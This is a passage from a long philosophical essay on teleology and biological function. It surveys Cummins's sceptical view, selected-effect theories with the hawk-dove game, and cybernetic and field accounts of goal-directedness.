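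The definition also leaves no room for malfunction, because a part has a function only if it is able to perform it. A heart with a hole in the wall between its chambers may be unable to circulate enough blood to keep the animal alive. By this definition, the heart then doesn't have the function of circulating enough blood, so it isn't failing to perform that function.

Cummins expected the objection that natural selection connects what an organ does with why it is there. He answers with the example of the contractile vacuole, a small sac that pumps excess water out of single-celled organisms in fresh water. Some marine species also have the sac, although they have no excess water to get rid of. He argues that the sac is almost certainly there for the same reason in both, so the reason can't be that it pumps out excess water. In his view, an organism has the sac because it inherited genes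 for it, and selection only removes some sets of genes from the population.

Ron McClamrock, in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, disputes this and argues that what a structure does can help cause its presence, even in evolved organisms. I think McClamrock is right about populations. If freshwater organisms without the sac burst and left no descendants, what the sac did for the survivors is part of why their descendants have it. Cummins may still be right that this doesn't make the sac *for* anything.

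### Davies and Rosenberg

Most philosophers regard the missing account of malfunction as a defect in Cummins's theory. Paul Sheldon Davies argues in *Norms of Nature* (2001) that the rival theories can't account for malfunction either. According to the main rival, hearts are for pumping because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped, so a heart that can't pump is failing at its job. Davies objects that if selection defines the kind by its success at pumping, an organ that can't pump doesn't belong to the kind and has no job to fail at. His opponents reply that an organ counts as a heart because of its descent, whether or not it works. Davies thinks our sense that something has gone wrong comes from our own expectations, because nearly all the hearts we know about pump.

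Davies and Cummins do not question human purposes, but Alex Rosenberg does. In *The Atheist's Guide to Reality* (2011), he argues that physics fixes all the facts and that physics contains no purposes. On its own, this doesn't show that purposes are unreal, because physics textbooks don't mention digestion either, and digestion is real. His more serious argument is that having a purpose requires thinking about an outcome, and that one lump of matter, such as a group of neurons, cannot be *about* anything else. He points to the sea slug, which learns to pull in its gill through changes in the connections between its neurons. We have no reason to say that those changes are about anything, and he thinks human memory consists of a vast number of similar changes. If he is right, then people, like sea slugs, do not have plans, although it seems to people that they do.

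### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's position lies between Rosenberg's and the belief that purposes are further facts about things. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes three ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we work from its material and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that it will work as it is supposed to, as most of us do with an alarm clock. In the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and goals and expect it to do whatever would be sensible given those. A person playing chess against a computer has little hope of predicting its moves from its circuits, but can often predict them by supposing that it wants to win and knows the rules.

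For Dennett, this success is enough to justify talk of goals. Supposing that a stone wants to stay where it is doesn't help us predict anything that we couldn't easily predict from physics. But attributing goals to the chess computer, or to an animal avoiding a predator, captures a pattern that someone who followed only the particles would miss. The pattern is there whether or not anyone notices it, so Dennett is not saying that we make purposes up. Kant had held that we must regard organisms as if they were purposive, but Dennett doesn't contrast this way of regarding them with a deeper truth about their purposes.

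Many philosophers say that tools get their purposes from us, while our own purposes are original. Dennett describes a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. Its owner moves it to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. Accepting that coin would have been a mistake in the United States, but in Panama it is what the machine is for. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what counts as a mistake depends on how people use the machine.

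Dennett then argues that we are in much the same position. Natural selection produced our brains, and what our inner states are for depends on that history and on our surroundings, just as what the machine's states are for depends on its makers and users. Selection has no mind, so there is no original purpose from which ours could derive, only more and less useful applications of the intentional stance.

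One difficulty is that people make predictions for a purpose. If a goal exists only because it is useful to attribute it, then someone seems to need goals already for the attribution to be useful. Dennett can answer that the patterns in behaviour don't depend on anyone using them. This avoids the circularity, but it also makes him sound less like a sceptic, because an animal's goal is then a real feature of how it behaves.

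### Purposes accepted in a hurry

Psychologists have since tested an idea close to Spinoza's, that people see purposes by default. Deborah Kelemen and her colleagues asked adults to judge explanations, for example that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. This is wrong, because oxygen is a by-product of how plants make sugar. The adults also judged control statements that did not involve mistaken purposes. Some had only a few seconds for each statement, while others had no time limit. The researchers reasoned that hurried people have no time to correct their first reaction.

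In an early experiment, undergraduates judged the statements under a strict time limit, a moderate one or none. Those given a limit accepted more of the mistaken purposes but did no worse on the controls. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies*, gave the test to working scientists, who normally reject such explanations. According to a summary by Rottman and colleagues (2017), physicists, chemists and geologists all accepted markedly more of the mistaken purposes when hurried, with no matching change on the controls.

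Humanities academics showed the same effect. The British Psychological Society reports that they accepted fewer of the statements than college students did, and no more than the scientists did. A long education therefore seems to reduce the tendency, but not to reduce it further if it is scientific. Liquin and Lombrozo (2018) cite evidence that people who think less reflectively also accept more purpose-based explanations.

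Later work supports the basic result but casts doubt on the interpretation. Davenport and Coley, in *Means to an end* (2025), again found that people accepted more mistaken claims about purpose under time pressure. But Roberts, Handley and Polito, in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?* (2022), ran two large online studies and concluded that such results are not evidence of a hidden belief in purpose. They found that the usual rules for discarding participants' answers leave different sorts of people in the hurried and unhurried groups. They also found that hurried people accept more false explanations in general, which would account for the difference. Their data did not support the assumption that accepting a purpose is effortless and rejecting one takes effort.

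This conflicts with the earlier finding that hurried people did no worse on the controls. If haste makes people accept all sorts of false statements, we learn about haste from the experiments and very little about purpose. For now, they support Spinoza less strongly than their fame suggests.

Even if Kelemen is right, the result would show only that the feeling that something has a purpose is poor evidence that it has one. It wouldn't show that nothing has a purpose, just as seeing faces in clouds doesn't show that there are no faces. The experimenters could count an answer as a mistake only because they already knew from science that trees don't produce oxygen for the benefit of animals. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* treats "eyes are for seeing" as uncontroversial and some other purposes as doubtful.

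### Accidents, failures and the sceptic's own purposes

A second reply to the sceptic is that biologists need to distinguish functions from lucky uses, such as the nose's use in holding up glasses. A good explanation of how a person with glasses reads will mention the nose, so Cummins's definition seems to imply that holding up glasses is a function of the nose, at least relative to that explanation. Cummins can say that the explanation isn't very interesting, but a biologist wants to say that it is the wrong sort of explanation.

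A good example supports Cummins. Suppose that flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, perhaps because they had plenty of food and no predators, and merely wasted energy. We would still say that a function of their wings is to enable them to fly, and anatomists would still study how they do it. Ruth Millikan introduced a different notion, "proper function", in her 1984 book. She has remarked that Cummins's discussion of functions had an entirely different aim from hers, and she treats both notions as apparently useful in biology. She suggests that his covers traits that now do something useful which they did not originally evolve to do. I find her view more plausible than the claim that only one notion of function is correct. But if biologists use both, then Cummins has explained one without showing that the other is a mistake.

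Malfunction is harder for the sceptic to explain. A surgeon who repairs a hole in a child's heart thinks that something is wrong with it. The sceptic can say that the standard comes from us, since we want the child to live and the hole makes that less likely. This works well enough for children and pets but is less convincing for a deep-sea fish that no one will ever know about. The sceptic has to say that the fish's heart doesn't pump and the fish dies, but nothing has gone wrong. This is consistent, but whether it is believable depends on whether anyone can identify a source other than us for the standard, and selected-effect theorists think they can.

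Human purposes are the hardest to give up because, as McDonough remarks, it is very hard to deny that people work to earn a living or write books to influence opinion. Rosenberg presumably wrote his book to convince readers, but if no one ever acts for a purpose, he did not. He can reply that his sentences cause changes in readers' brains without being about anything, and that calling this persuasion begs the question. That reply makes his position consistent, but he still has to explain why some of those changes count as learning the truth and others as error.

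Cummins doesn't face this problem, because his explanation of the sundial relies on somebody's reason for building it. Spinoza doesn't face it either, since he says in the appendix itself that people always act for an end. But he also refuses to treat human beings as an exception to the rest of nature. McDonough argues that Spinoza must therefore allow that other finite things act for ends too, namely to preserve themselves. Other scholars, such as Jonathan Bennett, read Spinoza as hostile to all purposes.

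Any sceptic who accepts human purposes and also believes that humans evolved like other animals faces the same problem, and has to say what humans have that pigeons and seedlings lack. The obvious answer is a mind that can represent an outcome in advance, which is Boyle's first step again. This answer excludes the seedling but probably not the pigeon, and it is hard to say whether it excludes the sea slug.

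## The view that natural selection gives traits their purposes

Fish have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped, which helped those ancestors survive and breed. According to selected-effect theorists, this history makes pumping the heart's function. On their view, a fish's heart that does not pump is failing at its function, even if no one ever finds out. Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, describes their theory as the orthodoxy in philosophy of biology.

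### Wright's formula

The theory developed from a general formula that the philosopher Larry Wright published in 1973. In his view, to say that the function of X is Z is to say two things:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a result of X's being there.

Hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping results from their being there. The second clause rules out some effects that would otherwise count as purposes. For example, oxygen is in the blood because it binds to haemoglobin, the protein that carries it. But the binding is how the oxygen gets there, not a result of its being there, so it isn't the oxygen's purpose. The oxygen is there to release energy from food.

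The first clause looks like backward causation, because a heart has to exist before it can pump. Justin Garson, a leading defender of the selected-effect theory, raises the puzzle with zebras, whose stripes seem to deter biting flies. He asks how an effect of the stripes can explain why zebras have them. The answer is that "stripes" covers the stripes of many zebras over many generations. A zebra today has stripes because stripes kept flies off its ancestors, not because its own stripes keep flies off it. The striped ancestors left more young than the plain ones, and the young inherited the stripes. Every cause in this explanation comes before its effect, as Buridan required.

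Wright meant his formula to cover artefacts as well as organs. For a sundial, the "because" refers to somebody's plan. The formula mentions neither plans nor natural selection, and Christopher Boorse argued in 1976 that it therefore counts too many things as functions. In one of his examples, a scientist is using a laser that gets chlorine gas through a rubber hose. The hose springs a leak, and the gas knocks the scientist out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there, so by Wright's formula the leak's function is to release gas. In another example, a man is too overweight to feel like exercising, and he stays overweight because he doesn't exercise. His weight meets both conditions, but nobody thinks its function is to prevent exercise.

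In each case, a thing lasts because of what it does, but doing that isn't its purpose. The leak, for example, would not be malfunctioning if it stopped releasing gas.

### Copies with a history

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by restricting the kind of history that can give a thing a function. For Millikan, a thing has the function of doing something only if it was copied, directly or through intermediate copies, from earlier things, and exists now because they did that. Neander's version is specifically about organisms. For her, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of that type did that added to the *inclusive fitness* of the organism's ancestors, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for the part. Inclusive fitness measures how well an organism passes on its genes, including the copies that its relatives pass on with its help. The leak has no function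 on either version, because it isn't a copy of earlier leaks that spread because they released gas.

Harvey poses a problem for the view that natural selection gives traits their purposes. He knew the purpose of the valves in the veins more than two centuries before Darwin published, so he can't have meant anything about natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. Neander says that the theory should capture what the relevant scientists mean by "function". Millikan says that she is explaining what functions are, not what anyone means by the word, much as chemists discovered that water is H2O long after people could recognise water. Millikan's reply seems better, because Neander's awkwardly implies that Harvey and a modern physiologist mean different things when they agree about what the valves do for the circulation.

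The appeal to history separates a trait's functions from its accidental effects, a distinction Cummins could draw only as a matter of degree. Hearts make noise when they pump blood, but a silent heart would have kept the fish's ancestors alive just as well. Similarly, noses can hold up glasses, but we don't have noses because our ancestors' noses did so.

The view also allows for malfunction. As Garson explains, an organ has a function because of its past, but its ability to perform that function depends on its present condition, so the fish's heart can have a function that it is unable to perform. A part can also have a function that it rarely performs. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still what sperm are for, because today's sperm descend from the few that did.

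Someone might object that the history of hearts shows only what earlier hearts did, not what this one ought to do. Garson himself compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock, and a rock's molten past doesn't set a standard for it to meet. He replies that by calling functions "normative" he means only that a thing with a function can fail to perform it. That is enough to distinguish a diseased heart from a healthy one, but it gives no reason to think that the failure is bad for anybody.

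A trait may also have spread for different reasons at different times. Early feathers may have spread because they attracted mates, then because they kept their owners warm, and later because they helped them fly. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths therefore proposed that only fairly recent selection determines a trait's function. By that rule, if pigeons no longer gained anything from flying, their wings would eventually lose the function of flight. Critics complain that nobody has said precisely how recent the selection must be.

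### Selection within one lifetime

Garson thinks the original theory is too narrow, because it gives functions directly only to things that reproduce. Nerve cells in the brain don't reproduce, and neither do the synapses through which they signal to one another, but some synapses last longer than others because of what they do.

Garson defines a function as an activity that caused a trait's "differential reproduction, or its differential retention, in a population". Differential retention means that some members of a group last longer than others because of what they do. Suppose two synapses form on the same cell in a young animal's brain. One regularly helps the cell respond to a certain sound, and the other contributes nothing. The brain strengthens the first, while the second weakens and disappears. On Garson's view, the surviving synapse now has the function of helping the cell respond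 to that sound, even if none of the animal's ancestors ever heard it. Learning by trial and error can also create functions, as when an infant finds that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one.

His main argument is that any reason to accept the original theory is also a reason to accept the wider one. The synapse is still there because of what it did in the past, but it may fail to do that tomorrow.

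Bourrat (2021) and others object that the wider theory gives functions to things that don't seem to have any. Hard rocks on a beach last longer than soft ones because they are hard, so the theory would give their hardness a function. Yet a hard rock that crumbles hasn't malfunctioned. Garson first answered that selection requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, which scattered rocks don't do. His critics then imagined rocks grinding together in a heap, smashing into one another as they fall down a mountain (Peter Schulte's example), or going round in a rock tumbler. Bourrat suggests accepting that the rocks have functions and treating them as an uninteresting case. Garson refuses, because biologists don't talk of rocks malfunctioning and a theory of function should fit what biologists say. He accepts that Schulte's example requires a substantive revision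 of his theory.

Another critic, Brandon Conley, would go back to requiring copies. The synapse could still have a function, because Millikan allows a thing to derive a function from whatever produced it, in this case a brain mechanism that evolved to select useful synapses. But requiring copies doesn't keep out all the unwanted cases. Mark Bedau has argued that clay crystals can probably undergo a kind of natural selection as they grow and split, and a crystal that fails to split hasn't malfunctioned either. The rocks and crystals suggest that selection alone is not enough to give a thing a purpose, and that it may also matter that hearts and synapses belong to something alive.

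### Hawks and doves

The selected-effect theory is supposed to explain why traits exist. Christie, Brusse and colleagues argue in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?* that it often doesn't. The zebra story assumes that stripes were better than no stripes however many zebras had them. But a trait's value often depends on how common it is. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and their usual model of it is the hawk-dove game.

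In this game, two animals compete for something worth V units of reproductive success. A hawk always fights for it. A dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. A fight between two hawks costs C, so each of them gets (V − C)/2 on average. If V is 2 and C is 4, the results are:

| | Meeting a hawk | Meeting a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk gets | −1 | 2 |
| A dove gets | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the proportion of hawks, and suppose that animals meet at random. A hawk then gets −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p on average, and a dove gets 1 − p. If a tenth of the animals are hawks, hawks average 1.7 and doves 0.9, so hawks become more common. If nine tenths are hawks, hawks average −0.7 and doves 0.1, so hawks become rarer. The two averages are equal when 2 − 3p = 1 − p, so p = 0.5. The population settles there, with both types averaging 0.5.

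The selected effect of a hawk's aggression is taking resources from doves, since this is how hawks gained whenever they did better than doves. But once the population has settled, hawks do no better than doves, so no advantage over doves can explain why half the animals are hawks. The explanation is the balance between the two types, which depends on both what hawks take from doves and the harm hawks do to each other in fights.

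Christie and colleagues give the Gouldian finch of northern Australia as a real example. Red-headed birds are aggressive and drive black-headed ones away from nest holes, but fighting one another leaves them less time and energy for raising young. About a quarter of wild birds have red heads. Saying that aggression is for winning nest holes doesn't explain this proportion, or why the red-headed birds haven't replaced the others.

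They also imagine a population of red-heads that a few black-heads join. In the game, this population starts at p = 1. Hawks then decline to half the population, and they never do better than doves along the way. Since selection never favoured the hawks, the theory seems to imply that their aggression has no function, even though the final population is the same as one that started with doves.

Okasha replies that selection can maintain a trait as well as spread it. Suppose that in the settled population doves stopped giving way to hawks, and the two shared the prize instead. A hawk would then average 0 and a dove 1, so hawks would die out. So hawks persist because they win against doves, however the population reached its balance. Okasha adds that a function is only part of the explanation for a trait. Even for the zebra's stripes, a full explanation would also have to include how zebras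 inherit them and what other patterns were available.

Garson similarly says that a function helps to explain why a trait's frequency is above zero, even if it is far below 100 per cent. Among ruffs, a kind of wading bird, about 1 per cent of males look like females, and he thinks their unusual features still have functions. Kingsbury also thinks that Christie and colleagues misunderstand what the theory is meant to do.

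These replies answer the original objection, but Dewey's *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection* gives a better version. It asks why, if a function need only be part of the explanation, only the helpful part counts. The fights between hawks explain the proportion of hawks as much as the prizes do, but nobody thinks that aggression is for getting into harmful fights. A defender can reply that a function is by definition an effect that raised reproduction, which is a matter of fact and not a value judgement. That seems fair, but then the explanatory role of functions doesn't settle which effects are functions, and the defender has chosen reproduction as the standard of success.

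Okasha thinks a different kind of case is more troubling. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types. Orange-throated males hold large territories and outdo blue-throated males, which hold smaller ones. Blue males outdo yellow-throated males, which look like females and sneak matings on other males' territories, and yellow males outdo orange ones. So each type repeatedly becomes common and then rare. On the selected-effect theory, all three strategies have functions, because each has had the advantage at times. But at any given time most of the males have a strategy that is losing out. Okasha concludes that talk of functions is out of place here, and that the theory works only where selection leaves organisms well adapted.

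### Whose purposes are they?

On the selected-effect theory, a trait's purpose comes from the history of a lineage. This requires no mind, and Garson insists that functions don't depend on anyone's values or interests. But that history is in the past, and an organism with no ancestors would have no functions, however healthy it was. The theory places the source of an oak's purpose in what happened to earlier oaks, whereas Aristotle placed it in the oak itself.

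The theory also explains how a plant's purposes arose without distinguishing those that people impose from those the plant has anyway. Garson allows that selection can work through people's choices, as it did when breeders picked out the sweetest beets. So a beet's extra sweetness can have the function of pleasing people, in the same sense that the root's original store of sugar has the function of feeding next year's flowers.

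A function need not benefit the organism that has it, either. When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, its barbed sting tears out of its body and the bee dies. But the sting defends a hive full of the bee's relatives, so it still has a function on Neander's definition. Some house mice carry a stretch of chromosome called the *t* haplotype, which disables sperm that lack it. A male with one copy passes it on to most of his young, though mice with two copies usually die or are sterile. Disabling rival sperm does nothing for the mouse, so it isn't a function on Neander's definition. It is one on Millikan's, since the haplotype is a copy of earlier ones and exists because they disabled sperm. Only the gene benefits. Selection can also leave a whole population worse off. In the hawk-dove game, the average payoff is 1 in a population of doves but 0.5 after hawks have spread.

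The theory does not appeal to what is good for the organism. Okasha considers this an advantage because it keeps values out of biology, but anyone who thinks that an oak's purposes must serve the oak will object to it.

The theory doesn't require any activity that directs a thing towards its end. A zebra's stripes deter flies just by being there. A seedling's growth is active and adjusts to obstacles, but on this theory that isn't what gives it a purpose.

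Some critics think the selected-effect theory reverses the order of function and selection. García-Valdecasas and Deacon argue in *Biological functions are causes, not effects* that functions come first and that selection follows from them. The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Functions* (2024) similarly defends the view that selection can favour an effect because it is already a function. According to the selected-effect theory, the pit in the first animal whose light-sensitive patch lay in one had no function, while its distant descendants' pits had one for doing exactly the same thing. The theorist can answer that the first pit was useful only by luck, just as noses happen to be useful for holding up glasses. This answer is consistent but hard to accept, because the pit helped the animal to survive from the start. The critics still have to explain, without mentioning history, what makes an effect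 a function.

Defenders can reply that a history of natural selection, without a designer, is enough for intrinsic purpose. That history explains why hearts are there and how they can malfunction, and the facts about it don't depend on what anyone thinks. In their view, biology doesn't need any further kind of purpose.

Other critics say that selection has taken the designer's place. Ratti and Germain argue in *A Relic of Design* that physiologists began to speak of functions when people believed that someone had designed organisms, and that the selected-effect theory fails to justify the practice now that biologists have given up that belief. In *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, Cuciniello (2026) describes the theory as saying that organisms have purposes because natural selection designed them, so that their evolutionary history, or our reconstruction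 of it, sets the norm. The charge would be unfair if it meant that the theorists were covertly assuming a mind, since selection has no foresight. But both views base an eye's purpose on something other than what it does for the animal that has it. For Paley, the purpose depends on what the eye's maker wanted, and for the selected-effect theorist it depends on what earlier eyes did.

Cuciniello gives the example of a goat born with two legs that manages to live. Under the selected-effect theory, the goat is defective because goats evolved to have four legs. Anyone who thought God had designed goats to walk on four legs would also call it defective. Both verdicts may be correct. But if the goat gets about, feeds itself and raises young, its body also, in a sense, does everything its own life requires, and the selected-effect theory leaves that sense out.

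## The view that goal-directedness is a pattern of behaviour

Some theorists look for a goat's purposes in what it is doing now, whereas selected-effect theorists look in the history of earlier goats. They call a thing goal-directed if it reaches the same end from different starting points and gets back on course when disturbed, whatever its ancestry and whether or not it has a mind. Engineers can build things that are goal-directed in this sense, and biologists can measure how well an organism does these things.

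### Torpedoes, clocks and cats

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay that they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

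In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) propose to study an object from outside, by comparing what affects it with what it does to its surroundings. They call its behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful in this sense because its hands are not moving towards any final condition, even though somebody designed the clock for a purpose. Their examples of purposeful behaviour include a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship, and they call its purposefulness "intrinsic".

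The torpedo steers by negative feedback, using signals from the ship to correct its course when it drifts off target. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour that feedback corrects in this way. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over before any correction could reach the muscles. A cat predicts where the mouse is going to be and runs there, whereas an amoeba only follows whatever it is reacting to.

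None of this requires a future event to cause a present one. The torpedo turns because of where the ship is now, not because of the coming collision.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also applied the analysis to people. A machine steering towards a moving light can turn too far, get a stronger signal from the other side, turn too far back, and swing more and more widely until it misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, do something similar when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Although Bacon had called inquiries into purpose barren, this one led to the hypothesis that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

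### A body in a cold room

Some philosophers wanted a description that would fit any way of reaching a goal, not only negative feedback. Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, Richard Braithwaite in 1953 and Ernest Nagel in 1961 developed the criteria now called persistence and plasticity. A persistent thing returns to its course after a disturbance, and a plastic thing can find that course from many starting points. A single lucky success does not meet these criteria. Braithwaite asked in how wide a range of circumstances the thing would still reach the goal. Nagel's main example was body temperature. In the cold, the blood vessels near the skin narrow and the glands produce more heat, and many different combinations of these changes lead to the same temperature.

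A simple equation shows what such a system does. Let x be the body's temperature and x∗ its target:

> dx/dt = −k(x − x∗) + d

The left side is how fast the temperature changes. On the right, k is how strongly the body corrects an error, and d is a steady disturbance. Suppose the target is 37 degrees, k is 0.5 per hour, and a cold room takes away 1 degree per hour, so d = −1. At 37 degrees there is no error to correct, and the body cools at 1 degree per hour. At 36 degrees the correction is half a degree per hour, so the body cools half as fast. At 35 degrees the correction is 1 degree per hour, which cancels the loss. The temperature therefore settles 2 degrees below the target, since d/k = −2. It settles there from any starting temperature, and returns there if someone warms the body for a while.

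The remaining error is unavoidable in this kind of system, because the body produces extra heat only when it is too cold. A larger k shrinks the error without removing it. Engineers remove it with integral control, which adds a correction based on z, the running total of past errors:

> dz/dt = x − x∗
>
> dx/dt = −k(x − x∗) − cz + d

Here c is the strength of the new correction. The temperature can stay steady only if z does, and z stops changing only when x equals x∗. If c is 0.06, the temperature falls to about 1.5 degrees below the target after four hours and then climbs. After a day it is within a tenth of a degree of 37, and the accumulated total supplies nearly all the heat the body needs to offset the loss.

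The mathematics also shows that watching a system's behaviour isn't always enough to identify its goal. Without integral control, a body with a target of 37 degrees that loses 1 degree per hour obeys the same equation as a body with a target of 35 degrees that loses nothing. An observer can't tell whether the body is failing to reach 37 or succeeding in staying at 35. Moving it to a warmer room doesn't help, since both descriptions predict the same rise. With integral control, the temperature returns to 37 in any room, and it would be perverse to say that the target was something else. So whether behaviour identifies a goal depends on how the system works inside.

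### How a bacterium finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* uses integral control. It swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then swims off in a new, roughly random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so it travels further towards the chemical than away from it. To respond to changes in concentration, it must return to its usual rate of tumbling after a while at any constant level, high or low. Biologists call this return "adaptation", in a different sense from Darwin's.

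Receptors on the cell's surface control how often it tumbles. The attractant makes them less active, so the cell tumbles less. One enzyme steadily attaches small chemical tags (methyl groups) to the receptors, which makes them more active. Another enzyme removes the tags, but only from active receptors. When the attractant arrives, tags therefore accumulate until activity returns to its old level.

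In 1999 Uri Alon and colleagues tested how well this works by varying the amount of the tagging enzyme from about half to about fifty times its normal level. The cells' usual rate of tumbling and the time they took to adapt changed a great deal. But after the researchers added an attractant, the cells returned almost exactly to whatever their usual rate had been. In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues explained why. In the standard model, the number of tags changes at a rate that depends only on how far the receptors' activity is from a fixed level, so the tags work like the running total z. Yi and colleagues argued that adaptation can stay this exact while the amounts of the proteins vary only if there is some form of integral control.

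Feedback here keeps the activity of the receptors constant, but that is a means of getting to food rather than the bacterium's goal. A further problem is that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it cannot use, as Julius Adler showed in 1969. Judged by behaviour alone, its goal would then be the useless chemical. A biologist would instead say that the goal is food and that the chemical has fooled the bacterium, but the bacterium swims in the same way whichever is its goal. Justifying the word "fooled" requires knowing what the behaviour did for the bacterium's ancestors or what it does for the bacterium's own life.

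### Teleonomy and the genetic programme

Biologists took up the cybernetic idea because target-seeking machines had made it respectable to talk about ends. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh coined the word "teleonomy" for the end-directedness of living things. He wanted biologists to be able to say that a turtle comes ashore to lay its eggs without implying that the future eggs cause it to do so. In his view, biologists can recognise that an organism has ends just by observing it, and natural selection explains how it came to be organised that way.

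Pittendrigh told Ernst Mayr that the 1943 essay had strongly influenced him, but his concept of teleonomy has little to do with feedback. Nahas points out that Pittendrigh identified teleonomy with adaptation in Darwin's sense and applied the underlying idea to anything organised, including an army or a tidy room. Pittendrigh never explained what makes organisation end-directed.

Mayr used "teleonomic" differently. In 1974 he defined a teleonomic process as one "which owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". In organisms this is the genetic programme, the instructions he believed DNA contains. The programme is material and exists before the process it guides, which answers Mayr's own worry about backward causes. He called a process "teleomatic" if it reaches an end through physical law alone, as when a stone falls to the ground. He also denied that evolution itself has goals.

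Mayr did not think that feedback was enough to explain goal-directedness. A thermostat uses feedback to keep a room at 20 degrees, but a person chose that temperature. In an organism, he thought, DNA sets the goal and feedback is only a means of reaching it.

The biochemist Jacques Monod gave teleonomy its widest audience. In *Chance and Necessity* (1970), he wrote that having a purpose or project is "essential to the very definition of living beings", a passage quoted in The New Atlantis' *Evolution and the Purposes of Life*. But he also held that science depends on refusing to explain anything by final causes, and he admitted that the two claims seem to contradict each other. He tried to reconcile them by arguing that purposeful structures are a result of copying and not a basic force in nature. DNA copies itself with occasional chance errors, and natural selection acts on those errors.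 Mayr, who wanted teleonomy to describe processes, complained that Monod had made it another word for adaptation.

The idea of a genetic programme has become less convincing over time. DNA does nothing until other molecules in the cell read it, and Nahas cites Evelyn Fox Keller's complaint that biologists treated genes as both the controllers and the things controlled. Experiments on flatworms raise a further problem. Researchers in Michael Levin's laboratory cut pieces from the worms and blocked the channels that electrically connect their cells for two days. Some pieces grew a head at each end. When the researchers cut these worms again weeks later, in plain water, the new pieces still grew two heads, although their DNA had not changed. So something other than the DNA sequence helps determine the shape that a flatworm regrows.

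*Mind Everywhere* argues that genetic programmes, adaptation and fields cannot adequately explain the results of manipulating the electrical networks that connect cells. It defends describing the goals of living systems in mental terms. The flatworm results don't seem to require mental terms. If the electrical state of the tissue stores which shape to rebuild, that shape could be a target in the same sense as 37 degrees.

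Mayr's word "programme" is also a problem, because a programme normally gets its purpose from a programmer, which makes that purpose extrinsic. If natural selection takes the programmer's place, then what DNA is for depends on evolutionary history, which Mayr had tried to keep out of his definition. If nothing takes the programmer's place, it is unclear why a malformed animal's DNA counts as garbled instructions for a normal animal rather than as instructions for the animal that actually developed.

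### Models of the future

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the free-energy principle, a more recent descendant of cybernetics. Its supporters describe an organism as having a generative model, a set of probabilities that connect possible states of the world with the sensations they would produce. The surprisal of a sensation is the negative natural logarithm of its probability according to the model. A sensation with a probability of one half has a surprisal of about 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a hundred has about 4.6.

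Calculating surprisal exactly requires summing over every possible cause of the sensation, which is usually impossible. But an organism can reduce another quantity, variational free energy, which is never lower than the surprisal. It can do this by improving its estimate of its surroundings, or by acting so that its sensations become less surprising. This account treats the target x∗ as an expectation. If an animal's model gives a high probability to the sensations of a body at 37 degrees, shivering in a cold room reduces its free energy.

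Minimising free energy is far too broad a criterion for purpose by itself, because one can describe even the weather as doing it. Some supporters therefore tie purpose to how far into the future a system's model extends. A simple system reduces only its present free energy. A person deciding whether to take a coat compares the free energy she expects if she goes out with it and if she goes out without it. On this account, a goal is a future state that the model represents as intended, so people can have goals and the weather can't.

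This meets Buridan's demand that something already present must play the role of the end, and it allows for goals that nobody reaches. It is less helpful for explaining oaks and seedlings, which probably don't compare possible futures. The mathematics also doesn't explain why cooling to 35 degrees would be a failure for the animal. If a model gave 35 degrees a high probability, warming up would be the surprising outcome.

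### Direction from outside

Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock place the source of direction outside the organism, whereas Mayr and the free-energy theorists place it inside. According to their field theory, a larger structure, called a field, surrounds a goal-directed thing and directs it. *Field goals* gives the examples of a sunflower, whose head follows the sun because the sun's rays surround it, and a driverless car that satellite signals guide to its destination. A bacterium in a cloud of dissolved food would be another. Because the field extends well beyond the thing, it still directs the thing after it has strayed, which accounts for both persistence and plasticity. The thing needs a mechanism to respond, such as a stem that can bend, but the field determines which way it goes.

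Field theory allows a thing's purpose to come from outside it without coming from a mind. Sunlight, for example, directs the sunflower, though nobody need have arranged it to do so. Paley had assumed that any purpose from outside came from a mind. McShea and Babcock also challenge the usual assumption that purpose divides sharply between internal and external, or between living and non-living things.

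Sunflowers are a less straightforward example than they seem, because young ones turn back to face east during the night, when there are no rays to follow. Hagop Atamian, Stacey Harmer and colleagues reported in 2016 that plants under a fixed overhead lamp kept up their daily movement for several days, because an internal clock helps to drive it.

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) propose to deal with such cases by distinguishing goal-directedness from *self*-directedness, which comes from fields inside an agent. The whole plant is larger than its cells and can direct their growth just as sunlight directs the plant. On their view, agency comes in degrees, depending on how many internal fields there are and how deeply they are nested.

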